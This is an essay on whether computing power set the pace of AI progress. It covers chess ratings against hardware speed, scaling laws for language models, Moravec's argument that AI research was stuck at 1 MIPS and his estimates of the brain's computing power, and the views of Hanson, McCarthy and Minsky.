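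In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec rated the best chess program of 1956 at about 800, a beginner's level. According to Hsu and colleagues, programs reached the level of a weak amateur in 1966 and a strong amateur ten years later. Bell Laboratories' machine Belle became the first to play at national master level in 1982, and Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, performed at grandmaster level in 1988. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Moravec rated the best machine of that year above 2,700.

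Several estimates of how much speed contributed to this rise are close to each other. Hsu and colleagues reported that Belle gained about 200 points for each extra ply. Each ply required a sixfold increase in speed, or 2.58 doublings, so each doubling was worth about 77 points, which they loosely rounded to "close to 100". *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of 31 programs with the number of positions they could examine, and found a gain of 242 points for every tenfold increase, or 73 points per doubling (242 × log₁₀ 2). It also quotes an estimate from IBM's own planning of 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling.

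These figures explain why chess ratings rose in a straight line. Taking the middle estimate, a program's rating is

rating = constant + 73 × log₂(speed)

If speed doubles every year, log₂(speed) rises by one a year and the rating rises by 73 points a year. If speed doubles every two years, the rating rises by about 36.5 points a year. Either way the rating rises in a straight line, because the logarithm of exponential growth is linear. In Thompson and colleagues' data for 1957 to 2019, the computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, which should have added 34 points a year, and the programs gained 37.6.

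AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports a similar pattern in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best program in each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings fit a straight line well, and the largest jump, in 2008, equaled only four years of normal progress. That jump coincided with both a new program and faster test computers.

The formula also helps explain why Herbert Simon was wrong when he predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Raising a program's rating from 800 to 2,700 takes 26 doublings in computer speed at 73 points each, so speed would have had to double every four or five months. Better programs could have reduced the number of doublings needed, but they would have had to be far better to meet Simon's deadline.

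The engineers behind Deep Blue made a more successful forecast from the same relationship. Kasparov was rated about 350 points above Deep Thought when he beat it in 1989, and the engineers added 200 because he had studied its games. They calculated that making up 550 points would take three more plies, or 6³ = 216 times the speed. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second, so its successor would need to examine at least 150 million. Deep Blue's speed in the 1997 match is usually given as 200 million positions a second. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports an average of 126 million for its longer searches and close to 200 million only in quiet positions.

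The forecast was accurate, but the match was not a clean test of it. An earlier version that examined 50 to 100 million positions a second had lost 4–2 to Kasparov in 1996. Campbell and colleagues then more than doubled the number of chess chips, but spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which judges positions, raising the number of features it recognised from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Nobody knows whether the faster machine would have won with the old evaluation function.

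Chess 4.5, a program that played at a strong amateur level in 1976, provides a cleaner test. Hsu and colleagues wrote that it played more than 200 rating points better on a supercomputer than on its usual machine, which was ten times slower. The program was the same, so only the computing power can explain the difference.

### The same pattern in five fields

Thompson and colleagues also looked for this pattern outside chess. They collected historical records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The table gives their results.

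| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained by computing | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather prediction | Temperature error, 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.30 to 0.36 °F less | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
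| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The weather example shows that diminishing returns don't require an exponential search. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how each affects its neighbours. Halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions gives eight times as many blocks, which takes about eight times the computing. The leading European forecasting centre reduced the width of its blocks from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 in 2016. By this rule, that 23-fold reduction took about 13,000 times the computing. The average error in American forecasts of the temperature three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, so a huge increase in computing roughly halved the error.

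Thompson and colleagues concluded that computing power mattered at least as much as everything else combined in most of these fields. This is plausible for chess and weather, but their statistics don't establish it. Computing power and performance both rose fairly steadily for decades, and any two quantities that do so will be closely correlated. Programmers were also improving their methods, and the correlation includes much of the effect of those improvements. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for computing implicitly includes the new methods needed to use it. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes to computing only 30 to 50% of the progress in chess programs from 2013 to 2021.

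The case for causation is stronger where it rests on experiments. To test whether a faster computer would improve their forecasts, American forecasters let a one-hour calculation run for two hours. If the forecast improves, the additional computing power caused the improvement.

Two of the five results are much less reliable than the others. The protein-folding line is based on only five systems, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers checked reported how much computing their systems used. The oil result is based on BP alone, because data for the other three companies in the planned study were missing or implausible. BP's computing grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase would have raised its success rate by more than 200 points. The paper's model offsets this with a decline of 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out. Neither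 effect could continue for long at that size, since a success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%.

In all five fields, each improvement of the same size takes ten times as much computing as the last. Researchers could afford this while chips were rapidly getting cheaper. If chips stop getting cheaper, each improvement will also cost ten times as much as the last, so Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow.

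### Scaling laws for language models

Language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, show diminishing returns in a different measure. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers measure its errors by the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

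Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models that ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns from data. They found that the loss depended strongly on the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing used for training, but only weakly on details of the model's design. When they divided the computing well between model size and text, the loss followed a power law:

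loss ∝ *C*^(−0.050)

where *C* is the training compute, the total computing used to produce the model. Ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%. One doubling reduces it by 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computing, or about a million times. If training compute doubled every year, the loss would fall by 3.4% a year, not much faster than most ordinary technologies improve.

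The relationship held over more than six orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that it was breaking down. They noted that it would have to flatten out before the loss reached zero.

Later work added a floor for this reason. Nobody can predict text perfectly, because a sentence that begins "she ordered a cup of" may continue with either tea or coffee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, gives the usual form as

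loss = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *L*∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and *A* and α depend on the experiment. The slope α can differ between ranges of computing, so the survey treats the law as a local description of the data and not as a universal theorem.

Researchers also changed their minds about how to divide computing between model size and training text. On Kaplan and colleagues' figures, a developer with ten times the computing should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that it was better to increase both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Developers could then get a lower loss from the same amount of computing by training smaller models on more text. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of this work, points out that returns still diminish, because each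 additional unit of model size, data or computing reduces the loss by less than the one before.

### Returns to computing in recent systems

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly look at performance on tasks instead of loss, and they differ on how quickly returns diminish. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) is among the most pessimistic. It fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, an academic multiple-choice test, and estimates that for the largest models each tenfold increase in computing adds only one or two percentage points. The fitted curve levels off near 95%, but this flattening is at least partly a property of the test. A model that already scores 90% can gain at most ten more points, and a gain of two points would remove a fifth of its remaining errors.

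Test scores also don't follow directly from the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites several studies that found a weak, noisy connection. One reason is that after a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, which can greatly change what it does with the same knowledge. The paper therefore estimates the best score that a model with a given amount of initial training compute is likely to reach.

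Developers can also use more computing power when a model runs, by letting it work longer on each problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the benefit depends heavily on the task. All six models tested on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, were still improving as they approached the limit of ten million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical test, all six had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

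In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten models work for hours on 71 research and engineering tasks. They found that the odds of the average score, meaning the score divided by its distance from 100%, grew roughly as a power of the running time. The average score rose from 38.3 at an early checkpoint to 44.9 at the end of the run, after two and a half to three times as much running time. The share of models making any progress on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. The returns also depended on the model. On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored similarly early on, but their scores diverged as they kept working.

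On these averages, doubling the running time raised the odds by roughly a fifth. Under the Elo formula for expected score, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so the 73 points gained from doubling speed in chess raised the odds by about half. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the chess figure comes from games between opponents and the other from scores on tasks, but the returns diminish in a mathematically similar way.

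### When small gains matter and when the slope changes

This conversion also shows that the gains look linear partly because of the scale used to measure them. The rise of 1,900 Elo points between 1956 and 1997 is a straight line on a graph of ratings, but in terms of odds it is an exponential increase of about 56,000-fold. Both graphs are accurate, so a straight line on one of them doesn't by itself show that progress was slow.

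Elo and loss do not measure usefulness. A chess program that gains a steady 40 Elo points a year is no threat to the world champion for decades, then overtakes every human player within a few years. Small gains can also matter a lot in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. But making a temperature forecast a third of a degree more accurate may make no difference to someone deciding whether to take a coat.

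The most serious limit is that a better algorithm can change the slope, meaning the number of rating points gained per doubling of speed. If a chess program had to examine all 35 moves at every ply, searching one ply deeper would take 5.1 doublings of speed instead of the 2.6 needed with alpha-beta search. At 200 points a ply, each doubling would then add 39 points instead of 77, so alpha-beta search doubled the gain from every later improvement in hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates that better chess algorithms together were equivalent to up to two or three orders of magnitude more computing power.

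Sometimes an algorithm removes the need for an exponential search. The number of possible routes across a road network grows exponentially with the number of junctions, but a method Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959 finds the shortest route in a number of steps at most proportional to the square of the number of junctions. A computer twice as fast can handle a network 41% larger in the same time, so exponential growth in speed gives exponential growth in the size of problem it can solve. Nobody knows how much of general intelligence depends on searching through possibilities and how much on avoiding that search, so nobody can use the record of chess to calculate how much each doubling of computing power would add to general intelligence.

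Diminishing returns therefore explain how hardware could improve a millionfold while ability improved much more slowly. They don't explain how ability could fail to improve at all, because the formula predicts steady gains as long as computing power keeps doubling. Chess programs made those gains, but chess was unusual. Moravec argued that the game's prestige gave its programmers access to the largest computers of each period, which most AI researchers did not have.

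## Whether AI research lacked computing power

Moravec argues that AI progressed slowly because most researchers never benefited from faster hardware. In his 1998 article, he wrote that general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the computers that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Each generation of researchers bought cheaper machines than the last. If he is right, AI and the hardware it ran on improved at about the same slow pace.

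### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec traced the plateau through the machines that AI researchers used. The few AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704. In the 1960s they moved to medium-sized machines such as Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-1 and PDP-6. For almost all of the 1970s they used the PDP-6's successor, the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. Stanford's AI laboratory got a 1.5-MIPS model late in the decade, but only as a gift from Digital for helping with the design. Many groups bought Digital's VAX in the early 1980s, and a few years later researchers began to get their own workstations, such as the Sun-3. Both machines ran at about 1 MIPS.

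The prices in this table are the round figures that Moravec (1998) gave in *Power and Presence*, except for the 1990 price, which is from his article.

| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Supercomputer of the time | $10 million | under 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
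| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

A computer's power is its price multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. Over these decades, computing power per dollar rose about 100,000-fold, but the price of an AI researcher's computer fell 10,000-fold, so the computer's power rose tenfold. This agrees with Moravec's chart, where AI computers start at about 0.1 MIPS. AI computers therefore gained some power during the plateau, but they doubled in power only about every nine years, while hardware in general doubled in less than two.

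Moravec's figures are rough. The IBM 704 carried out about 40,000 instructions a second, or 0.04 MIPS, but Moravec credited it with "a good fraction of a MIPS". Digital sold the PDP-1 for about $120,000, but he priced machines of its class at a few million dollars. The rise in speed may therefore have been closer to 25-fold than tenfold, and prices fell less regularly than the table shows. Both corrections are small compared with a factor of 100,000.

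The plateau ended because prices could hardly fall any further. By 1990 a computer cheap enough for anybody's desk ran at 1 MIPS, and after that researchers got the full benefit of better chips. Moravec wrote that the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. That power grew more in those eight years than in the previous thirty.

### Why researchers bought cheaper computers

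The military provided most of the funding for early AI laboratories in the United States. This funding continued after the first reasoning and translation programs disappointed, because the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 had made the government fear another surprise. Support for military-related research then fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and laboratories had to apply for small grants from science agencies and companies. Moravec measured the decline by the price of the computers they could afford, which fell from $10 million to $1 million. He gave no totals for research funding, and a laboratory with the same budget could also spend less on each computer by buying several small ones.

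A large grant from Britain's Science Research Council helped set up AI research at Edinburgh University in the 1960s. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the Council was worried by the early 1970s that British AI was not delivering what it had promised. It asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who was not an expert in the field, for a report. Lighthill's *Part I Artificial Intelligence* gives the milder reason that grant applications had become so large and varied that the Council needed a general view. In *Lighthill Report* (1972), he described the result as a lay person's view of AI after two months of reading and discussion. Agar argued in *What is science for?* that the Council had steered this apparently independent report from the start.

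Lighthill supported research on automation and on computer models of the brain, but strongly criticised basic work on robots and language. British academics and the Council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Part of the background to the report was a dispute about hardware, in which Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC-10, a later name for the PDP-10 that most American researchers used. British researchers were therefore struggling to get even the 1 MIPS that Moravec complained about.

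These cuts came after disappointing results, so they cannot explain those results. A shortage of computing power could be the original cause only if researchers already had too little in the 1960s, when they still used some of the largest machines available.

The cuts also don't explain the 1980s, when funding recovered somewhat. Moravec said the money kept going to cheaper computers because there were now more research groups, each wanting its own machine. In *The big freeze* (1998), the caption to his chart, he wrote that AI computers became more numerous as they became cheaper, and that their growing number absorbed the gains in efficiency. He thought necessity was the main reason, but he also blamed habit and a lingering belief, held by his Stanford adviser John McCarthy, that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

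### How much computing a brain is worth

To show that early machines had far too little computing power, Moravec had to estimate how much would be enough. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than most of the brain. The retina detects edges and movement by comparing brightness between neighbouring points and successive moments, and sends the results to the brain through the optic nerve. The nerve has about a million fibres, and Moravec estimated that each one signals what is happening in its patch of the image about ten times a second.

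Robot vision programs did a similar job, and needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina's work would therefore take

100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS

Moravec put the volume of the brain at 100,000 times that of the retina. If all nerve tissue does about as much computing per unit of volume, the brain is worth

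1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

He also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. By his estimates, a 1 MIPS computer matches about 1,000 nerve cells, fewer than an insect has, and AI researchers had worked for thirty years with a hundred-millionth of the computing power they needed.

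Moravec thought Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a chess position, so Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible, so the match is weak evidence for the estimate.

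The journal published readers' responses and Moravec's answers in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected that the retina is a poor sample of the brain. It is a thin, specialised sheet, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more in the same space. He also objected to scaling up by volume. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. But multiplying Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 1,000 to 10,000 gives only 1 to 10 million MIPS, so if cells are the right thing to count, his figure for the brain was too large.

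Sandberg's other estimate is a hundred times Moravec's figure. He grouped the cells of the cortex into about 100 million columns and supposed that each connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, matching the cortex would require 10 billion MIPS.

Moravec replied that two small cells take the same resources as one large one, so he expected evolution to maximise computing per unit of volume rather than per cell. He rejected counting signals because the result of a computation is what matters, and the brain may need many signals to produce a simple result. He conceded that the retina is untypical, but did not know whether it is more or less efficient than the rest of the brain. It may be more efficient because it has to be thin enough to see through, or less efficient because the rest of the brain could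 evolve better designs without that limit.

A more basic problem is that the factor of 100,000 assumes too small a retina. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but an adult's retina covers about eleven square centimetres. With that area and Moravec's thickness, the brain is only about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and his method gives roughly 3 million MIPS, which is close to what Sandberg's count of cells implies.

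Moravec's own estimates had risen. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he first compared switching in the brain with switching in computers and arrived at a trillion operations a second, or 1 million MIPS. In the mid-1980s he used the retina and the number of cells and got 10 million. In the 1990s he used volume instead of the number of cells and got 100 million. Together with Sandberg's, these estimates range from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a difference of about 13 doublings. The date at which hardware becomes sufficient is therefore uncertain by 13 years if computing power doubles every year and by 27 if it doubles every two.

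If Moravec's final figure is right, the plateau made little difference to whether anyone could build a general intelligence by 2001. A laboratory that still paid $10 million for a computer in 1990 would have had about 10,000 MIPS, which was 10,000 times the power of a $1,000 computer but 10,000 times too little. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer for about $6 million that did just over 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of what Moravec thought a brain needs. No computer passed 100 trillion until IBM's Blue Gene/L did in 2005. The plateau better explains why AI programs improved so little from one decade to the next.

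### Skills that improved with faster computers

Moravec's main evidence that computing power set the pace of progress is that machines could do more as researchers got more of it. In his own field, robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS a patch of grey, and 100 MIPS a road. In the 1980s mobile robots could not reliably cross a room, but by 1998 they had driven across the country.

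Faster computers also let researchers use different methods. Programs that read printed text began to work well in the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, but programmers had to describe the parts of each letter by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn new typefaces from examples. In 1992 researchers at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a speech program that recognised several thousand words and had been trained on hundreds of hours of recordings. It needed a 15-MIPS workstation and special circuits that supplied another 100 MIPS.

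Mathematical reasoning is another example. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. The same run on a 1-MIPS computer would have taken almost five years.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, reached a similar view in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2006). He credited much of the practical progress of the 1990s and 2000s to hardware that became about a thousand times faster per euro each decade. He saw few fundamental advances in algorithms, and thought fairly simple statistical methods for speech, translation and vision had become feasible because personal computers could finally run them. He also credited the growing supply of data on the web in the same years, so his account doesn't separate the effect of computing power from that of data.

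The economist Robin Hanson objected to this kind of evidence, pointing out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought computing power was the limit in those fields. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. If they were right, Moravec had taken his examples from the fields where faster computers were most likely to help, and those examples are weak evidence about the rest of AI.

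Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He thought that most of what people do intuitively is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster computers would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not really answer, but he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got enormous computers. He insisted that computing power was what limited the rate of progress at the time.

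EQP gives Moravec's argument some support, since Hanson's list did not include proving theorems. Language models support it more strongly, because they acquire knowledge by processing huge amounts of text, so a shortage of knowledge in them is partly a shortage of computing power.

### A thousand researchers or ten

Hanson also asked whose computer AI progress was supposed to depend on. If it depends on the computer of a typical researcher, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing everyone else, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would recommend that. If it depends on the most powerful computer that any AI researcher can use, Moravec had to show that nobody had much more than 1 MIPS before 1990, but his history covered only typical machines.

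Moravec said that supercomputers had been out of reach except in a few special fields. Most of the handful that existed were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and the few million dollars that AI researchers had spent on computers over decades would not have bought one. He calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would have made each of them a hundred times more powerful. That equals about seven years of progress at one doubling a year, but he thought the political reaction would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's own logic, concentrating the equipment would have been an improvement even with that cut. His arithmetic was right, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the sites is ten times as much for each.

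Moravec then worked out a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a computer, which starts at 100 MIPS. The price of computing power halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with a computer each will have to wait about 20 years. If *N* researchers share the computing budget instead, they will have enough in roughly

year = 20 − log₂(1,000 / *N*)

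The last column below multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Human-level AI | Total years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2× | year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8× | year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100× | year 14 | 140 |

Dismissing 99% of the researchers saves only six years, and the ten who remain must make all the necessary discoveries with less than a hundredth of the work. Moravec did not believe they could, because he thought that discoveries depend on luck and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". His model slightly understates the computing power available to the ten, because it gives them the others' computers but not the others' salaries. Spending those salaries on computers would almost double their computing power and save another year.

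Hanson said the model still needed a production function, a formula for how quickly researchers make discoveries given their number and their computing power. If adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day computers became cheap enough.

By this point Moravec had accepted that progress depends on the number of attempts as well as the size of the computers, so the plateau looks partly like the result of a sensible choice. Researchers in 1985 could have shared one large machine, but they preferred to have a hundred small ones and try a hundred ideas. That choice was bad only if none of those ideas could work at 1 MIPS. Moravec believed this about robot vision in particular, and had good evidence for it.

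### Two attempts to supply the hardware

The obvious test is to look for AI researchers who did get powerful computers. Hanson mentioned the Connection Machine, which the company Thinking Machines developed with AI in mind. It had thousands of simple processors working at once. A handful of AI laboratories received one, a CM-2 with 4,096 processors.

Moravec had used a CM-2 himself during a sabbatical at its manufacturer, Thinking Machines, in 1992. He tried half a dozen ways of running a robot mapping program on it. The program repeatedly lined up two grids of data, and the processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS on his ordinary desktop workstation. He said that other users had the same experience and that the AI laboratories hardly used their CM-2s. A later model, the CM-5, would have suited them better, but even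 the smallest cost a few million dollars.

So AI researchers had the processors but could not use most of their power. This problem was familiar in robotics. According to Moravec, special vision computers usually took about five years to become usable, and by then a general-purpose machine was just as fast and cost less. His account explains why the Connection Machine did not produce a leap in AI, but he had a stake in that explanation, and other programs may have suited the machine better than his did. He also said that he and others had run learning programs on dozens of networked workstations for weeks during holidays, so some researchers could, at least occasionally, use much more computing power than one machine provided.

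Japan's Fifth Generation project fits Moravec's argument less well. Japan's trade ministry started it in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build parallel computers for logical reasoning. In his response to Moravec, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch wrote that the project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but that "not much came out of it". Duch thought an intelligent machine needed the right structure as well as speed.

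Moravec answered with a general point about scale, that a human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, and said nothing about Japan. He could have replied that the Japanese project sped up explicit logical reasoning, which he considered the conscious surface of thought. He could also have said that the project was far too small by his standards, since even in 1998 the largest supercomputers reached only a few million MIPS. Both replies are reasonable, but the second would excuse any failure before about 2005. The project is still evidence against the simpler idea that any large increase in speed would have made the AI of the 1980s succeed.

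### What the records of training show

Later estimates of the computing used to train particular AI systems seem at first to contradict Moravec. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute for the 19 well-known learning systems it covered from 1952 to 2010 doubled every 21.3 months, with a 95% range of 17 to 29 months. That is about as fast as Moore's law, with no sign of a plateau. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found a doubling time of about two years between 1959 and 2012, and concluded that AI's funding crises had only a small effect on training compute.

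But training compute is speed multiplied by running time, and Moravec wrote only about speed. On the trend that Sevilla and colleagues found, a typical system took about 700,000 operations to train in 1960 and about 84 billion in 1990. A computer doing a million operations a second would finish training the 1960 system in less than a second and the 1990 system in about 23 hours. Researchers could have increased training compute by a factor of more than 100,000 by running the same computer for a day. Real 1-MIPS machines needed several instructions for each arithmetic operation, so training the 1990 system might have taken a week or more, but that was still possible.

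This workaround could not last, because by 2010 the trend had reached 200 trillion operations, which would have taken such a machine more than six years.

The records also cover only a small part of AI. Sevilla and colleagues had about one system for every three years, chosen partly for its fame, and counted only the computing used in the final training run. Both studies left out systems that did not learn, including the expert systems that attracted heavy funding in the 1980s. OpenAI's chart labels no systems between the Perceptron, an early neural network that it dates to 1959, and NETtalk, a late-1980s program that learned to pronounce English, so it is weak evidence about the funding cuts of the 1970s. OpenAI also warned that the older estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten.

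The two accounts are therefore compatible. Most AI programs probably did run on computers of about 1 MIPS for decades, while a few learning programs used more and more computing because they ran for longer. But the records are evidence against the stronger claim that no part of AI used much more computing before 1990.

The plateau ended after 2010. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the growth since 2010 at 4.4 times a year, mostly because developers spent more. Falling budgets per machine had cancelled out the progress in chips during the plateau, but now rising budgets added to it. AI chips' performance for their price improves by 49% a year, which accounts for only about a quarter of the doublings in training compute.

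AI improved dramatically in the same years, as Moravec would have expected. This makes his explanation seem more plausible than it did in 1998, although researchers also had better methods and far more data.

### The forecast for the 2020s

Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. His timetable left some room for delay, because if the 500 MIPS of 1998 had kept doubling every year, researchers would have had 100 million by about 2016.

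Measured literally, in instructions per second, home computers are still well short in 2026. A fast desktop processor might have sixteen cores, each completing about three instructions per clock cycle, at five billion cycles a second. That is 240,000 MIPS, about 1/400 of what is needed.

If graphics chips are included, however, Moravec's forecast was remarkably accurate for one made almost thirty years ahead. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a card for home computers, went on sale in 2025 at a list price of $1,999. It does about 105 trillion floating-point operations a second, slightly more than the 100 trillion instructions a second in Moravec's estimate. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so after inflation the card costs about the $1,000 he forecast, though the buyer still needs a computer to put it in.

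The card reaches that speed only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once, which was also true of the Connection Machine. Neural networks consist mostly of such operations, so the restriction that ruined Moravec's mapping program affects them much less. Moravec had not expected special hardware to win. When Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, suggested in 1998 that cheap reprogrammable chips could give home computers Deep Blue's power for many other tasks, Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped but said the advantage might not last.

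His prediction for memory was much less accurate. He expected computers to have about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, as they had throughout their history, so one that matched the brain's speed would have 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5090 has about 32,000 megabytes, roughly 1/3,000 of that amount.

Moravec's estimate is also for a machine that already has its skills, and learning them takes far more computing. By 2022 the largest training runs in Sevilla and colleagues' data had reached about 10^24 operations, which would take a home computer doing 100 trillion operations a second more than 300 years. Moravec had anticipated this problem and expected manufacturers to train programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copy the results into each robot. A thousand of the home computers would finish the same training run in about four months.

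Researchers do not yet know whether 100 million MIPS is enough for a human-level mind. The most capable AI systems of 2026 run in data centres, and nobody has a program that gives a $2,000 card human-level intelligence. Because Moravec specified "very efficient programs", neither the lack of such a program nor the existence of the hardware shows whether he was right.

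## Whether the missing ingredient was ideas or knowledge

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, did not think slow computers had held the field back. He wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Those computers ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec considered far too slow.

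McCarthy argued that a program can do only what its designers understand well enough to put into it. Computers had plenty of speed and memory, he wrote, and could do some things that children learn only as teenagers, but they still lacked some abilities of a two-year-old. He also thought that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to match a person, its designers must not understand how to do the task efficiently. He gave chess programs as an example and complained that researchers had turned chess into a competition, which he compared to geneticists after 1910 spending their time breeding fruit flies for races.

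This inference is too quick. A grandmaster consciously considers few positions, but if Moravec was right, the brain does the equivalent of 100 trillion instructions a second, most of them unconsciously. The machine may only seem to need more computation because nobody can see how much the person uses.

The board game Go later provided a test. In 2007 Go programs were very weak, and McCarthy thought this was because they lacked a mechanism people use to divide a position into parts, analyse each one and work out how they interact. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its designers trained neural networks on 30 million positions from human games, let the program play against itself, and ran it on more than a thousand processors. They did not program the mechanism McCarthy had described. He was right that Go needed a new idea, but the idea was a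 way to make good use of far more computing.

McCarthy did not expect new ideas to come at predictable times. In *John McCarthy*, a transcript of his remarks, he joked that if AI took 200 years, the hardest part of the textbook to write would be explaining why nobody had thought of it 200 years earlier. Leibniz invented binary numbers, but it took another 150 years before George Boole developed the simplest form of modern logic.

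### Minsky's complaint about narrow work

Minsky also thought that ideas were missing, but he blamed his colleagues for not looking for the right ones. The Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003) quotes him as saying that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", and that graduate students were wasting three years of their lives soldering robots. In *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, Minsky, Singh and Sloman wrote more calmly that building a machine with common sense had once been one of AI's main goals. Most researchers, they said, had retreated from it and developed special techniques that each worked well on one class of problem and badly on almost everything else.

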